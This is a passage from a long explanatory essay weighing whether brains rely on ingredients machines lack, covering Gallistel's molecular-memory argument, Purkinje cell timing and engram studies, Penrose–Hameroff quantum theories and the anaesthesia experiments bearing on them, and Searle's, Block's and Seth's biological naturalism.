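Third, Gallistel argues that a synaptic weight is a poor place to store a number. In a standard network model, the receiving cell registers only the product of the weight and the rate at which spikes arrive. If the product is 28, the weight could be 4 and the rate 7, or the weight 14 and the rate 2. Gallistel accepts that a synapse can hold information, and cites a study that found at least 26 distinguishable synapse sizes in the hippocampus, enough for 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26). But he asks how the rest of the brain could read those bits.

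Weights are also hard to read because each one can combine the effects of many experiences. In the Hopfield network described earlier, storing a pattern adds 1 to the weight between two neurons if both are active or both are silent, and subtracts 1 if only one is active. After the network stores three patterns, a weight of 1 means that two patterns raised it and one lowered it, but that weight alone doesn't show which pattern lowered it.

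Neither problem rules out synaptic memory. A circuit could read a weight by sending a known signal. If it sends 4 spikes and the product is 28, the weight is 7. A Hopfield network can recover whole patterns from its mixed weights because it uses all of them together. Gallistel's stronger point is that advocates of synaptic memory have not proposed a code for numbers that experimenters could look for.

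*Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* accepts something like Gallistel's conclusion for more sophisticated thinking, but defends network models of the ant. A network can hold a position in the continuing activity of its neurons, without a stored symbol. But such activity tends to fade. If it fades with a time constant of one hour, the first steps of an hour-long trip have only 37 percent of their proper influence by the end, and the ant will misjudge the way home. Gallistel therefore thinks the ant needs a store that doesn't fade.

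### Why molecules would make a good store

RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, is a chain of units called nucleotides. Nucleotides come in four kinds, so each one can hold 2 bits. A chain of 11 has about 4 million (4¹¹) possible sequences, more than enough to give each of the million millimetres in a kilometre its own label. A cell uses one molecule of ATP to add a nucleotide, and about 100 million to send one spike and recycle the transmitter.

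Gallistel calculates that an ant could store its position in two RNA strings using fewer than 100 molecules of ATP over a whole trip, but that figure covers making the strings only once. An ant that takes a million steps in an hour takes one every 3.6 milliseconds, while Gallistel's figures imply that a 21-bit string takes about a fifth of a second to build. The ant would take more than 50 steps in that time, so something else would have to count them before the RNA could record the total. The energy argument still holds, because even a million new pairs of strings would use about 22 million molecules of ATP, less than a quarter of what one spike uses.

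Storing memories in molecules would be efficient, but that doesn't show that brains do it. Gallistel admits that DNA is an unlikely place for new memories, because information normally flows out of it, not into it. He suggests short RNA strings, chemical marks on DNA, or proteins that switch between two shapes. Nobody has found machinery that records a learned distance in any of these and later converts it back into spikes. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* likewise describes the lack of a confirmed mechanism as a key challenge for the molecular model.

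### A cell that learns an interval

The best evidence for Gallistel's view comes from eyeblink conditioning. If a tone repeatedly comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. It has learned the interval as well as the connection between the two events. The learning takes place in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, whose output depends on large neurons called Purkinje cells. These cells normally fire dozens of times a second and hold back the neurons that cause the blink. After training, they pause at the right moment and the eye closes.

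A change in synaptic weight alone does not explain the delay, because it alters how strongly a cell responds but the response is still immediate. The usual explanation relies on granule cells, the small neurons that send signals to Purkinje cells. If some granule cells are active early in the interval and others late, learning can change only the synapses of those active near the end. *Comparing the Representation of a Simple Visual Stimulus across the Cerebellar Network* lists several ways the network could produce this staggered activity, including chains of delays and granule cells that oscillate at different frequencies.

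Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, removed the staggered input. They worked with ferrets whose cerebrum they had disconnected from the rest of the brain. They replaced the tone with a steady train of electrical pulses, typically 100 per second, applied directly to the granule cells' axons. They replaced the puff with stimulation of the separate fibre that signals a threat to the eye. The steady pulses carried no information about when the threat signal would come.

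The Purkinje cells learned the timing anyway. *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* (Johansson, 2015) reports results from 23 cells trained on intervals of 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The pause in firing was deepest less than 75 milliseconds before the second signal was due. After training, the researchers varied the length of the pulse train from 17.5 to 800 milliseconds, and the pause still matched the learned interval. One cell, trained first on 200 milliseconds and then on 350, developed a second pause near the end of the new interval.

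The team also used drugs to test other explanations. Blocking the inhibitory signals from neighbouring cells left the pause largely unchanged, so those cells were not producing it. Blocking the glutamate receptor mGluR7 stopped the input from triggering the pause. This receptor starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) also reports that a single volley of input spikes is enough to trigger the pause, and that its start and end times are proportional to the trained interval.

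This is strong evidence that a Purkinje cell can store a duration, but much weaker evidence for a code that stores numbers of every kind. Johansson suggests that the cell has a limited set of proteins and selects the ones that make its chemical reactions run at the right speed. Such a cell would work like an hourglass, which measures three minutes without containing a symbol for the number three. The rest of the brain could use the cell's pause to time a blink, but it could not add the interval to another unless some circuit first converted it into a more general form.

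The exact location is also uncertain. In *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses of Purkinje cells*, Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) present a model in which molecules at individual synapses store the interval. The model is consistent with Gallistel's view that a single weight is not enough, but it keeps the memory at the synapse.

Network timing may still explain longer intervals. *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation to learn to track long time intervals* (Garcia-Garcia, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from mice that were learning to wait for a drink of water. Activity in many granule cells rose at different rates until the water arrived, and the rise lasted longer when the mice learned a longer delay. The usual explanation depends on varied input of this kind. The result is compatible with the ferret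 experiment, since a brain could use both mechanisms.

### RNA from trained sea slugs

In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (2018), Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues tried to move a memory from one animal to another. *Aplysia* is a sea slug with about 20,000 neurons. It pulls in its siphon when touched, and keeps it in for longer after a series of electric shocks. This heightened response is called sensitization.

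The researchers extracted RNA from the nervous systems of trained slugs and injected it into untrained ones, which then showed the heightened response too. The effect required DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA that can change which genes are active. RNA from trained animals also made isolated sensory neurons, but not motor neurons, easier to excite. Carney (2018) notes in *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia* that this laboratory's research points to the cell nucleus as a place where the slug stores memories.

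But sensitization is a very simple memory. A slug can become generally jumpy without storing a fact about the world, and RNA could produce that state by making sensory neurons more excitable, without encoding what happened to the donor. A more convincing test would be to train two groups of donors on different facts, such as a short interval and a long one, and check whether each recipient behaves according to its donor's training.

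### Learning without a nervous system

People usually remember more from several short study sessions than from one long one. In 2024 Kukushkin and colleagues found a similar effect in two lines of human cells that are not part of any nervous system, one derived from kidney. They gave the cells chemicals that activate molecules involved in memory formation, and used a glowing protein to measure the activity of a gene that those molecules control. Four spaced pulses switched the gene on more strongly and for longer than one continuous pulse. *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* bases part of a theory of consciousness on this result, but the experiment measured only gene activity, which is not evidence about experience.

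Single-celled organisms learn too. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell, contracts when disturbed but gradually stops responding if the disturbance repeats. Eckert and colleagues showed in 2024 that models of simple networks of reacting molecules can reproduce the main features of this kind of learning. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes small genetic circuits that could let a cell learn in this way, become sensitized, and benefit from spaced training.

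These results make it more plausible that neurons also record their past in chemical reactions. A kidney cell that responds more to spaced pulses has stored something about its recent history, but so has a thermostat that is slow to cool. The results therefore do not show that neurons store facts like distances this way.

### Memories that light can recover

In 2015, Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues reported the experiment that both sides cite most often. They trained mice to fear a box and labelled the hippocampal neurons that were active during training so that light could switch them on. Immediately afterwards, they gave some mice a drug that prevents cells from making new proteins. In these mice, the labelled neurons' synapses did not strengthen as usual, and the mice froze much less when they returned to the box. But when the researchers switched on the labelled neurons with light, the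 mice froze as if they remembered.

Supporters of storage inside cells take the result to show that the memory did not depend on stronger synapses. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites it as evidence for this, along with work on *Aplysia*. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* also cites evidence that memories in *Aplysia* can outlast the loss of synapses.

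Those who think memory is stored in connections argue that the same experiment shows a memory can be stored in the pattern of which neurons connect to which, even if the connections are no stronger than usual. Ryan's team found that labelled neurons in one part of the hippocampus still connected preferentially to labelled neurons in the next. On this view, the memory survived in that pattern of connections, but the synapses were too weak for the sight of the box to activate it.

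The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers chose which neurons to activate and so supplied part of the information that a normal animal has to find for itself. Freezing also reveals little about what the mouse remembered. In the work described earlier, Cardozo and colleagues created or removed fear in mice by strengthening or weakening particular synapses. Their results are better evidence that synaptic strength matters in ordinary recall, but they do not rule out an additional store inside the cell.

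### How a synapse could outlast its molecules

Critics of the synaptic account also point out that most synaptic proteins have half-lives of only 2 to 5 days, according to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*. With a half-life of 5 days, about one original molecule in 4,000 is left after two months, yet people remember events for decades.

A pattern can outlast its molecules if the cell keeps replacing them in the same places. In 2024 Tsokas, Sacktor and colleagues reported a way this could happen. An enzyme called PKMζ keeps synapses strong, and another protein, KIBRA, attaches to recently strengthened synapses and holds the enzyme there. When the team used drugs to stop the two proteins from binding, strengthened synapses weakened again, and mice lost memories up to a month old. The same treatment did not affect memory in mice that lacked PKMζ.

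This mechanism of memory is molecular, but it works by maintaining a synaptic weight. It weakens the argument from short-lived proteins without explaining how a brain reads a number, which is Gallistel's question. Cells also constantly break down RNA, so a memory made of RNA would need something to copy or protect it.

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman proposed a way to combine the two accounts. He distinguishes between an animal's model of how the world works and the quick guesses it makes about its present situation. In his theory, molecules inside cells store the model, such as the fact that a certain tone comes 200 milliseconds before a puff of air. Synapses store the information that lets the animal quickly recognize, from what it sees and hears, that the model applies. If a cell could use its stored model to rebuild lost synaptic changes, that would explain why some memories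 return after those changes disappear. However, the theory depends on molecules that nobody has identified.

### What neuroscientists believe

A 2016 review claimed a "clear consensus" that the engram lies in particular groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, tested this claim by surveying 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three were engram researchers, and the other 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

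In the survey, 70.5 percent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Fewer, 45.6 percent, thought a specific memory could in principle be read from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules, and 32.1 percent disagreed.

Participants also estimated the chance that a perfectly preserved brain would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent, with few in between. The median was 30 percent among the engram researchers and 50 percent among the others, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

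Only 12.1 percent of the engram researchers and 7.3 percent of the conference group responded, so the results may not represent neuroscientists in general. The main question also presents synaptic strength and molecular detail as alternatives, although a synapse's strength depends on its molecules. Some participants who agreed with the statement added that the answer could "go either way". Most neuroscientists in the survey disagree with Gallistel, but many of them have little confidence in their answer.

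### What a molecular store would mean for machines

Confirming Gallistel's view would undermine models of the brain more than it would limit machines. A simulation based on a connectome would start without most of the animal's memories, even if every synaptic weight were correct. To include those memories, neuroscientists would have to find the molecular code and read it in each cell.

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity would also change. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could hold about 59 terabytes. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons also stored a million bits in molecules, that would add about 11,000 terabytes. The million-bit figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much a neuron could store this way. A large data centre can hold far more than 11,000 terabytes.

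Gallistel's theory is unusual among those that propose a missing ingredient, because digital computers already have the kind of memory he thinks brains need. These computers write a number to a known location, keep it unchanged and retrieve it for any later calculation. He suggests that brains may compute in much the same way. An artificial network that learns only by changing its weights may lack this kind of memory, but a programmer can add it, and Gallistel cites a proposal to do this.

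## The view that quantum processes matter

Quantum physics explains how atoms bond, so all chemistry depends on it, including the chemistry of neurons. Nobody disputes this, and it doesn't set brains apart from computers, because transistors depend on quantum physics too. Some researchers make the stronger claim that the brain uses delicate quantum states to process information or produce experience. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose goes further, arguing that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate.

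The delicate states are superpositions, in which a particle combines two or more states, such as two positions. The combination behaves differently from an ordinary mixture only while its parts keep a fixed relation to each other, called coherence. Contact with the surroundings destroys coherence, a process called decoherence. Many quantum computers run close to absolute zero to delay decoherence, whereas the brain is warm and wet.

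### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's case starts from mathematics. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply mechanically. Penrose built on it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a program F proves every truth about whole numbers that human mathematicians can establish, and proves nothing false.
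2. Gödel's method turns F into a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.
3. If F proved G, then G would be false. But F proves nothing false, so F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
4. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they can establish G.
5. F therefore fails to prove something that mathematicians can establish, which contradicts the first step. No such program exists.

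Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not computation. He also thinks that the brain is entirely physical and that computers can calculate the consequences of the known laws of physics. So he expects there to be an undiscovered physical law whose results no program can calculate.

The main objection is to the fourth step. Mathematicians can establish G only if they know that F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Otherwise, they can only establish "if F is consistent, then G is true", and F can prove that too. A program that matched human mathematicians might be too long for anyone to check, and the mathematicians might not recognize it as a description of their own reasoning.

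Human mathematicians may also be inconsistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he took to be sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. If a faithful model of human reasoning contained errors like this, Gödel's theorem would not apply to it.

Penrose answers that mathematicians find and correct their mistakes, so the argument should concern what they can establish beyond doubt. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that any reasoner who is certain of being free from error runs into a contradiction, whether or not that reasoner is a program. The contradiction Penrose derives would then be a reason to reject the certainty, not the idea that mathematicians are programs. These objections remove Penrose's main reason for thinking that mathematicians can't be programs, though they don't prove that they are.

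### Microtubules and gravity

Penrose looked for his missing law in a disputed part of quantum physics. A computer can solve the equation that describes how a superposition develops. But a measurement always gives a single result, and physicists disagree about how this happens. One idea is that the superposition collapses, leaving only one of its states.

Penrose proposes that gravity causes the collapse. In general relativity, mass bends space and time, so an object in two places at once would bend them in two ways at once. He thinks this is unstable and lasts for a time of about:

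t = ħ / E_G

Here ħ is a constant of quantum physics, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational energy it would take to separate the two versions of the object. More mass in superposition means a larger E_G and a faster collapse.

The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and serve as tracks for transport. They are built from a protein called tubulin. In the theory he and Penrose developed, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), each tubulin can be in a superposition of two slightly different shapes. Many tubulins share one superposition until gravity collapses it. Each collapse is a moment of experience, and the resulting shapes influence how the neuron fires.

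Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describe how the theory's numbers have changed. Penrose and Hameroff originally set t at 25 milliseconds to match brain waves that repeat 40 times a second. This makes E_G about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, roughly a trillionth of the thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, and requires about 20 billion tubulins. In 2014 they shortened t to 10⁻⁷ seconds, so coherence has to last only that long, but across about 10¹⁵ tubulins. To explain how such fast events could produce slow brain waves, they suggest that oscillations with slightly different frequencies interfere, as two nearly identical musical notes produce a slow beat.

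The equation for t, the time before a superposition collapses, is easy to compute, so Penrose's non-computable element must lie in how the resulting state is selected. Nobody has written down a law for that selection. Even if physicists found that gravity causes collapse, they would not have shown that the outcome is non-computable.

### How long coherence could last

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly the brain's surroundings would destroy a superposition. He first considered a neuron that is both firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would then be both inside and outside the cell, and a collision with any one of them would be enough to destroy the superposition. The time it lasts is therefore:

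τ = 1 / (N·Λ)

N is the number of ions and Λ is the rate at which each collides with other particles. If a single ion keeps its coherence for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, a million ions keep theirs for about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule lasts 10⁻¹³ seconds.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agree that neurons are not in superpositions of firing and not firing, but reject Tegmark's figure for microtubules. Tegmark assumed that the two versions of the microtubule's state were at least 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR, the atomic nuclei in each tubulin shift only by about their own width, some ten million times less. The force on a nearby ion is then almost the same in both versions, so the ion disturbs the superposition much less. This change alone lengthens the estimate of how long the superposition lasts to about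 10⁻⁶ seconds. Hagan and his co-authors also treated tubulin's electric charge differently and accounted for how water weakens electric forces.

| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with a protective gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
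| A spike | about 10⁻³ |
| Collapse in the original Orch OR | 2.5 × 10⁻² |

Without the gel, even the corrected time is at least 250 times too short for the original theory. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the gel, made of another structural protein called actin, surrounds bundles of microtubules and keeps the nearby water ordered. It would form while the quantum process runs and then liquefy to let the result out. They also use this cycle to answer another of Tegmark's objections, that any quantum system in the brain would lose coherence as soon as it interacted with neurons.

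The corrected figure probably still favours the theory, because it uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin. Orch OR needs billions to share a superposition, and larger superpositions normally lose coherence faster. On the other hand, Tegmark's formula implies that coherence times get shorter as the temperature falls, the opposite of what experimenters see. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they don't accept that Tegmark's calculations rule out every quantum theory of the brain.

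### A search for collapse underground

Physicists have also tested gravity-related collapse outside the brain. In the simplest version, the Diósi-Penrose model, collapse slightly jolts charged particles, which should make them give off faint radiation. StatNano (2022), a nanotechnology news site, describes a search for this radiation with a germanium detector surrounded by lead and copper. The team found none in two months. In 2020 they reported that the result helped them rule out the simplest version of the model, and they later examined what it meant for Orch OR.

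The result weakens the physical basis Penrose proposed for non-computable thought, but a version of the theory in which collapse gives off no radiation could survive. The search doesn't bear on whether brains use quantum coherence in some other way.

### Light energy in microtubules

Other experimenters have looked directly for quantum effects in microtubules. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it as a glow. In 2024 Babcock and colleagues reported signs of superradiance in microtubules, in which many molecules emit light together and faster than they would separately. Ma and Wang describe this as tens of thousands of tryptophans acting cooperatively, with larger assemblies glowing more strongly. The effect occurred at room temperature, so warmth does not destroy every collective quantum effect in a protein.

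The superradiant state involves electrons that have absorbed light, whereas the state proposed in Orch OR involves whole proteins in two shapes at once. The superradiant state also shows no sign of gravity-related collapse. An ultraviolet photon of the kind tryptophan absorbs carries more than 150 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature. Inside the dark skull, that energy would have to come from chemical reactions. The experiment used microtubules outside a living brain and did not test whether neurons use the effect.

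In a related experiment, Kalra and colleagues measured how far absorbed energy travels through a microtubule. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, it travelled an average of 6.6 nanometres, and two anaesthetics reduced this to 5.6 and 5.8. Hameroff and his supporters regard this as a successful prediction. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin, whereas Orch OR requires coherence across many neurons. The anaesthetics may also have changed the electrical surroundings of the tryptophans without affecting anything that matters for consciousness.

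### Anaesthesia in rats

If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilizes microtubules should delay unconsciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They anaesthetized each rat repeatedly with isoflurane, before and after an injection of epothilone B, and timed how long the rat took to lose the reflex that turns it back onto its feet. After the drug, seven of the eight rats took longer, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds. The researchers timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

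All the sessions with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats may have been developing a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could add about 40 seconds at most. But four rats that never received the drug also became 69 seconds slower over about 70 days. After a break, they slowed by a further 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as the treated rats. When the team left out eight outlying measurements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drug's effect was 13 to 43 seconds, which includes the 40-second estimate for tolerance. Rats given dummy injections on the same schedule would have been a better comparison. According to Ma and Wang, a 2025 study in mice broadly replicated the effect with other drugs that act on microtubules.

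Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, takes it as support for a quantum theory of consciousness. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), he points out that the strength of anaesthetic gases closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil, and that half a dose of one gas plus half a dose of another has the effect of a full dose. He thinks these facts suggest that the gases share a single main target, and cites simulations in which binding to tubulin predicts the strength of several gases.

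Microtubules could affect anaesthesia without quantum coherence, because neurons use them to carry materials to their synapses. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be consistent with conventional theories. Wiest replies that isoflurane's known effects on synapses don't seem to involve microtubules, but he accepts that isoflurane acts partly through receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* proposes another target. The rat experiment didn't measure any quantum state, so it can't show that one was involved.

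*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* reports Baars and Edelman's objection that plant cells and brain regions not associated with consciousness also contain microtubules. Wiest sees this wide distribution as a strength of the theory, because anaesthetics also stop movement in plants and single-celled organisms. But unless plants are conscious, their response suggests that anaesthetics can act on microtubules without affecting experience.

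### Xenon and nuclear spin

The gas xenon is an anaesthetic, and it comes in several isotopes, which differ in the number of neutrons in the nucleus. Some of these nuclei have spin, a quantum property that makes them act like tiny magnets. In 2018 Li and colleagues measured the concentration of each isotope at which mice typically lost the righting reflex. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* gives their results:

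| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105% |

The last figure is slightly more than pure xenon at normal pressure would provide. The isotopes have the same electrons and nearly the same mass, so they should behave almost identically in ordinary chemistry. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* concludes that, if other experiments confirm the difference, nuclear spin may play a part in xenon's effect on consciousness.

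Such a result would be evidence that a quantum property affects anaesthesia, but explaining it wouldn't require anything like Orch OR. A radical pair, which is two molecules that each have an unpaired electron, could explain it. The electrons' spins can switch between two joint states that lead to different chemical products, and a nearby nuclear spin changes how often they switch. Coherence would then alter a chemical reaction in the brain without storing a thought or linking distant neurons.

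### Phosphorus spins and brain scans

The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed in 2015 that phosphorus nuclei could carry quantum information between neurons. Nuclear spins interact only weakly with their surroundings, so they can stay coherent much longer than moving ions. In Fisher's theory, a chemical reaction entangles the spins of two phosphorus nuclei, so they share one quantum state even when apart. Each nucleus then becomes part of a Posner molecule, a cluster of nine calcium ions and six phosphates that protects its spin. If entangled clusters enter different neurons, they could release their calcium at the same time and make both neurons release transmitter together.

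Ma and Wang report mixed evidence for the theory. Some calculations suggest that the clusters could protect the spins well, but others give coherence times too short for the theory to work. In 2020 Chen and colleagues tested two isotopes of calcium in mice: calcium-43, which has a nuclear spin that should disturb the entanglement, and calcium-40, which has none. Both made anaesthesia lighter, with no significant difference between them. This counts against Fisher's theory, although the team did not measure the phosphorus spins. Two isotopes of lithium had different effects on animals' behaviour, but lithium affects neurons in many ways that don't involve Posner molecules. Nobody has directly observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule.

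In 2022 Kerskens and López Pérez reported MRI signals in awake people that followed the heartbeat, and interpreted them as a sign of entanglement in the brain. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce similar signals. Ma and Wang wrote in an April 2026 review that no independent group had published a replication. Like Fisher's theory, this work bears on whether the brain uses quantum coherence, but not on whether a computer could simulate the result.

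### What a quantum brain would mean for machines

If the brain did use quantum coherence, an ordinary computer could still calculate its behaviour, though perhaps extremely slowly. A program generally has to store 2ⁿ numbers to describe n particles with two possible states each, one number for every combination of states. For 50 particles, that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would fill 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. For 300 particles, the count exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The size of the calculation is the obstacle, but each step follows a known equation, so quantum coherence in the brain would not contradict the physical Church-Turing thesis.

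A quantum computer, which engineers have already built on a small scale, avoids much of this computation because its own parts can be in superpositions. Quantum coherence in the brain would therefore be an omitted mechanism that a different kind of machine could include. Tegmark describes Penrose as holding that a successful simulation of the brain needs a quantum computer. But Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem would rule out quantum computers too, because an ordinary program can calculate everything that a standard quantum computer does, given enough time and memory. His view therefore requires a new law of physics, and no experiment has yet found one.

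Wiest also argues that quantum processes would make the brain better at thinking. For example, some quantum models of associative memory can store exponentially more patterns than a Hopfield network. But some ordinary networks also have exponential capacity, at least in theory, so a large memory would not show that the brain uses quantum physics. He also cites psychological experiments in which people's answers depend on the order of the questions, a pattern that the mathematics of quantum probability describes well. But an ordinary computer can use the same mathematics, and a large network of ordinary neurons might behave the same way.

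Wiest thinks entanglement explains why experience is unified, because an entangled system has a single physical state that its parts don't have separately. This argument does not depend on what the brain can do. As with McFadden's electromagnetic field, simulating the state would not produce it, so an ordinary computer might answer like a person without having a person's experience. A quantum machine with the right kind of entanglement might have that experience. Ma and Wang think this is a step towards linking physics to experience, but they point out that the theory still doesn't explain why a particular quantum collapse should feel like seeing red.

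## The view that living matter itself is required

This view is mostly about consciousness, and many of its supporters accept that machines can be intelligent. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does, so a computer that imitates intelligent behaviour well enough may be intelligent. He argues that experience is different and that probably only living things have it. He thinks some forms of intelligence might need biology too, but his main argument does not depend on this.

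This view is called biological naturalism. Its supporters disagree about which feature of a living brain matters, and some of the features they propose could exist in a machine. Seth admits in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a 2026 essay for Noema magazine, that biological naturalism is a minority position. Eric Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent by 2100.

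### Causal powers and what carries them

John Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, coined the term "biological naturalism" for his view that brains cause consciousness in roughly the way stomachs cause digestion, through the particular biology of the organ. He argued that a program only specifies how to rearrange symbols, which stand for something only because people interpret them. Seth describes an argument that builds on this: if running a program were enough for consciousness, whether you were conscious would depend on how an observer interpreted your brain, but your consciousness doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

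Searle thought a machine could be conscious if its causal powers were at least equal to the brain's, much as an electric motor can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine if it delivers as much power. Engineers can measure a motor's power, but Searle did not identify the causal powers that produce experience, so his argument gives no way to check whether a particular machine has them.

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, tries to be more specific in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025). He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the physical mechanism that carries it out. Fragility, for example, is a role because a fragile object breaks when something hits it. Glass is fragile because its molecules are disordered, and cast iron because it contains tiny cracks, so the same role has two realizers.

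Functionalists think consciousness is a role, while Block thinks it may depend on the physical state that fills the role. He drew a similar contrast in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), using the global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available across the brain for reasoning, decisions and speech. A functionalist identifies consciousness with this availability, whereas someone with Block's view identifies it with the biological process that makes the information available.

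Block calls the mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations "subcomputational". If a neuron's computation is adding up its inputs, the subcomputational part is the movement of ions and transmitters that does the adding. In a January 2026 interview with Carroll, he said that a nervous system might use different ions, and that he thinks the mechanism matters rather than the particular materials.

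Block's main candidate is electrochemical signalling. Neurons turn chemical signals into electrical ones and back again, and he finds it suggestive that this kind of nervous system led to complex animals such as insects, octopuses and people. By contrast, much of the comb jelly's nervous system is purely electrical at one stage of its life. The comb jelly is a sea animal that may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree, and Block thinks its purely electrical kind of system did not lead to complex animals.

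This is weak evidence. Comb jellies have survived for more than 500 million years, and even they use chemical synapses where the nervous system meets the sense organs and muscles. Block acknowledges that biologists still disagree about which branch is the oldest. More importantly, chemical synapses may have helped animals by making learning easier. That would be a computational advantage, and a program can change its weights without chemistry. Supporting his view would require a case in which the chemistry changes an animal's experience while its computation stays the same. Such a case would be hard to recognize, because anything an animal does to show its experience is a product of the computation.

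Block told Carroll that he gives each side a 50 percent chance, because we can judge other beings only by extrapolating from ourselves and don't know which of our features to use. A chatbot looks like a better candidate for consciousness than an insect if we go by computation, but a worse one if we go by subcomputational mechanisms.

Block also described what might persuade him that an AI is conscious. Today's chatbots learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe their own experiences, so it is no surprise that they talk as if they had experiences too. He would be more impressed if developers removed every first-person point of view from the training data and the system developed one anyway. If it didn't, that would be only weak evidence against consciousness, because he thinks that young infants and many animals are conscious without being aware of themselves, and a machine might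 be too.

An older thought experiment of Block's shows why he distrusts conversation as a test for a mind. It describes a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type in an hour. The machine could pass for human just by looking up replies. Nobody could build it, because even with only 27 characters, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But its possibility in principle is enough to show that good answers do not guarantee a mind. The thought experiment doesn't show that biology matters, because the machine also differs from a person in its computation, looking replies up rather than working them out.

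The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* asks why a subcomputational mechanism would not be just another computation. The movement of ions carries out a neuron's role, but it is also a pattern of causes and effects that something else could presumably carry out. Block answers that if we keep going to lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't computational, unless the universe itself is made of information. The post sums up its reaction as "Where's the mechanism?" and reports that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau reacted similarly. Block concedes that nobody has found such a mechanism and that his view needs a breakthrough.

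### Prediction and staying alive

Seth offers a more detailed link between life and experience. He starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. The brain compares each signal with a prediction and corrects the guess:

new estimate = prediction + k·(signal − prediction)

The number k lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the signal is more reliable compared with the prediction. If the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees, the signal indicates 36, and k is 0.25, the new estimate is 36.75 degrees.

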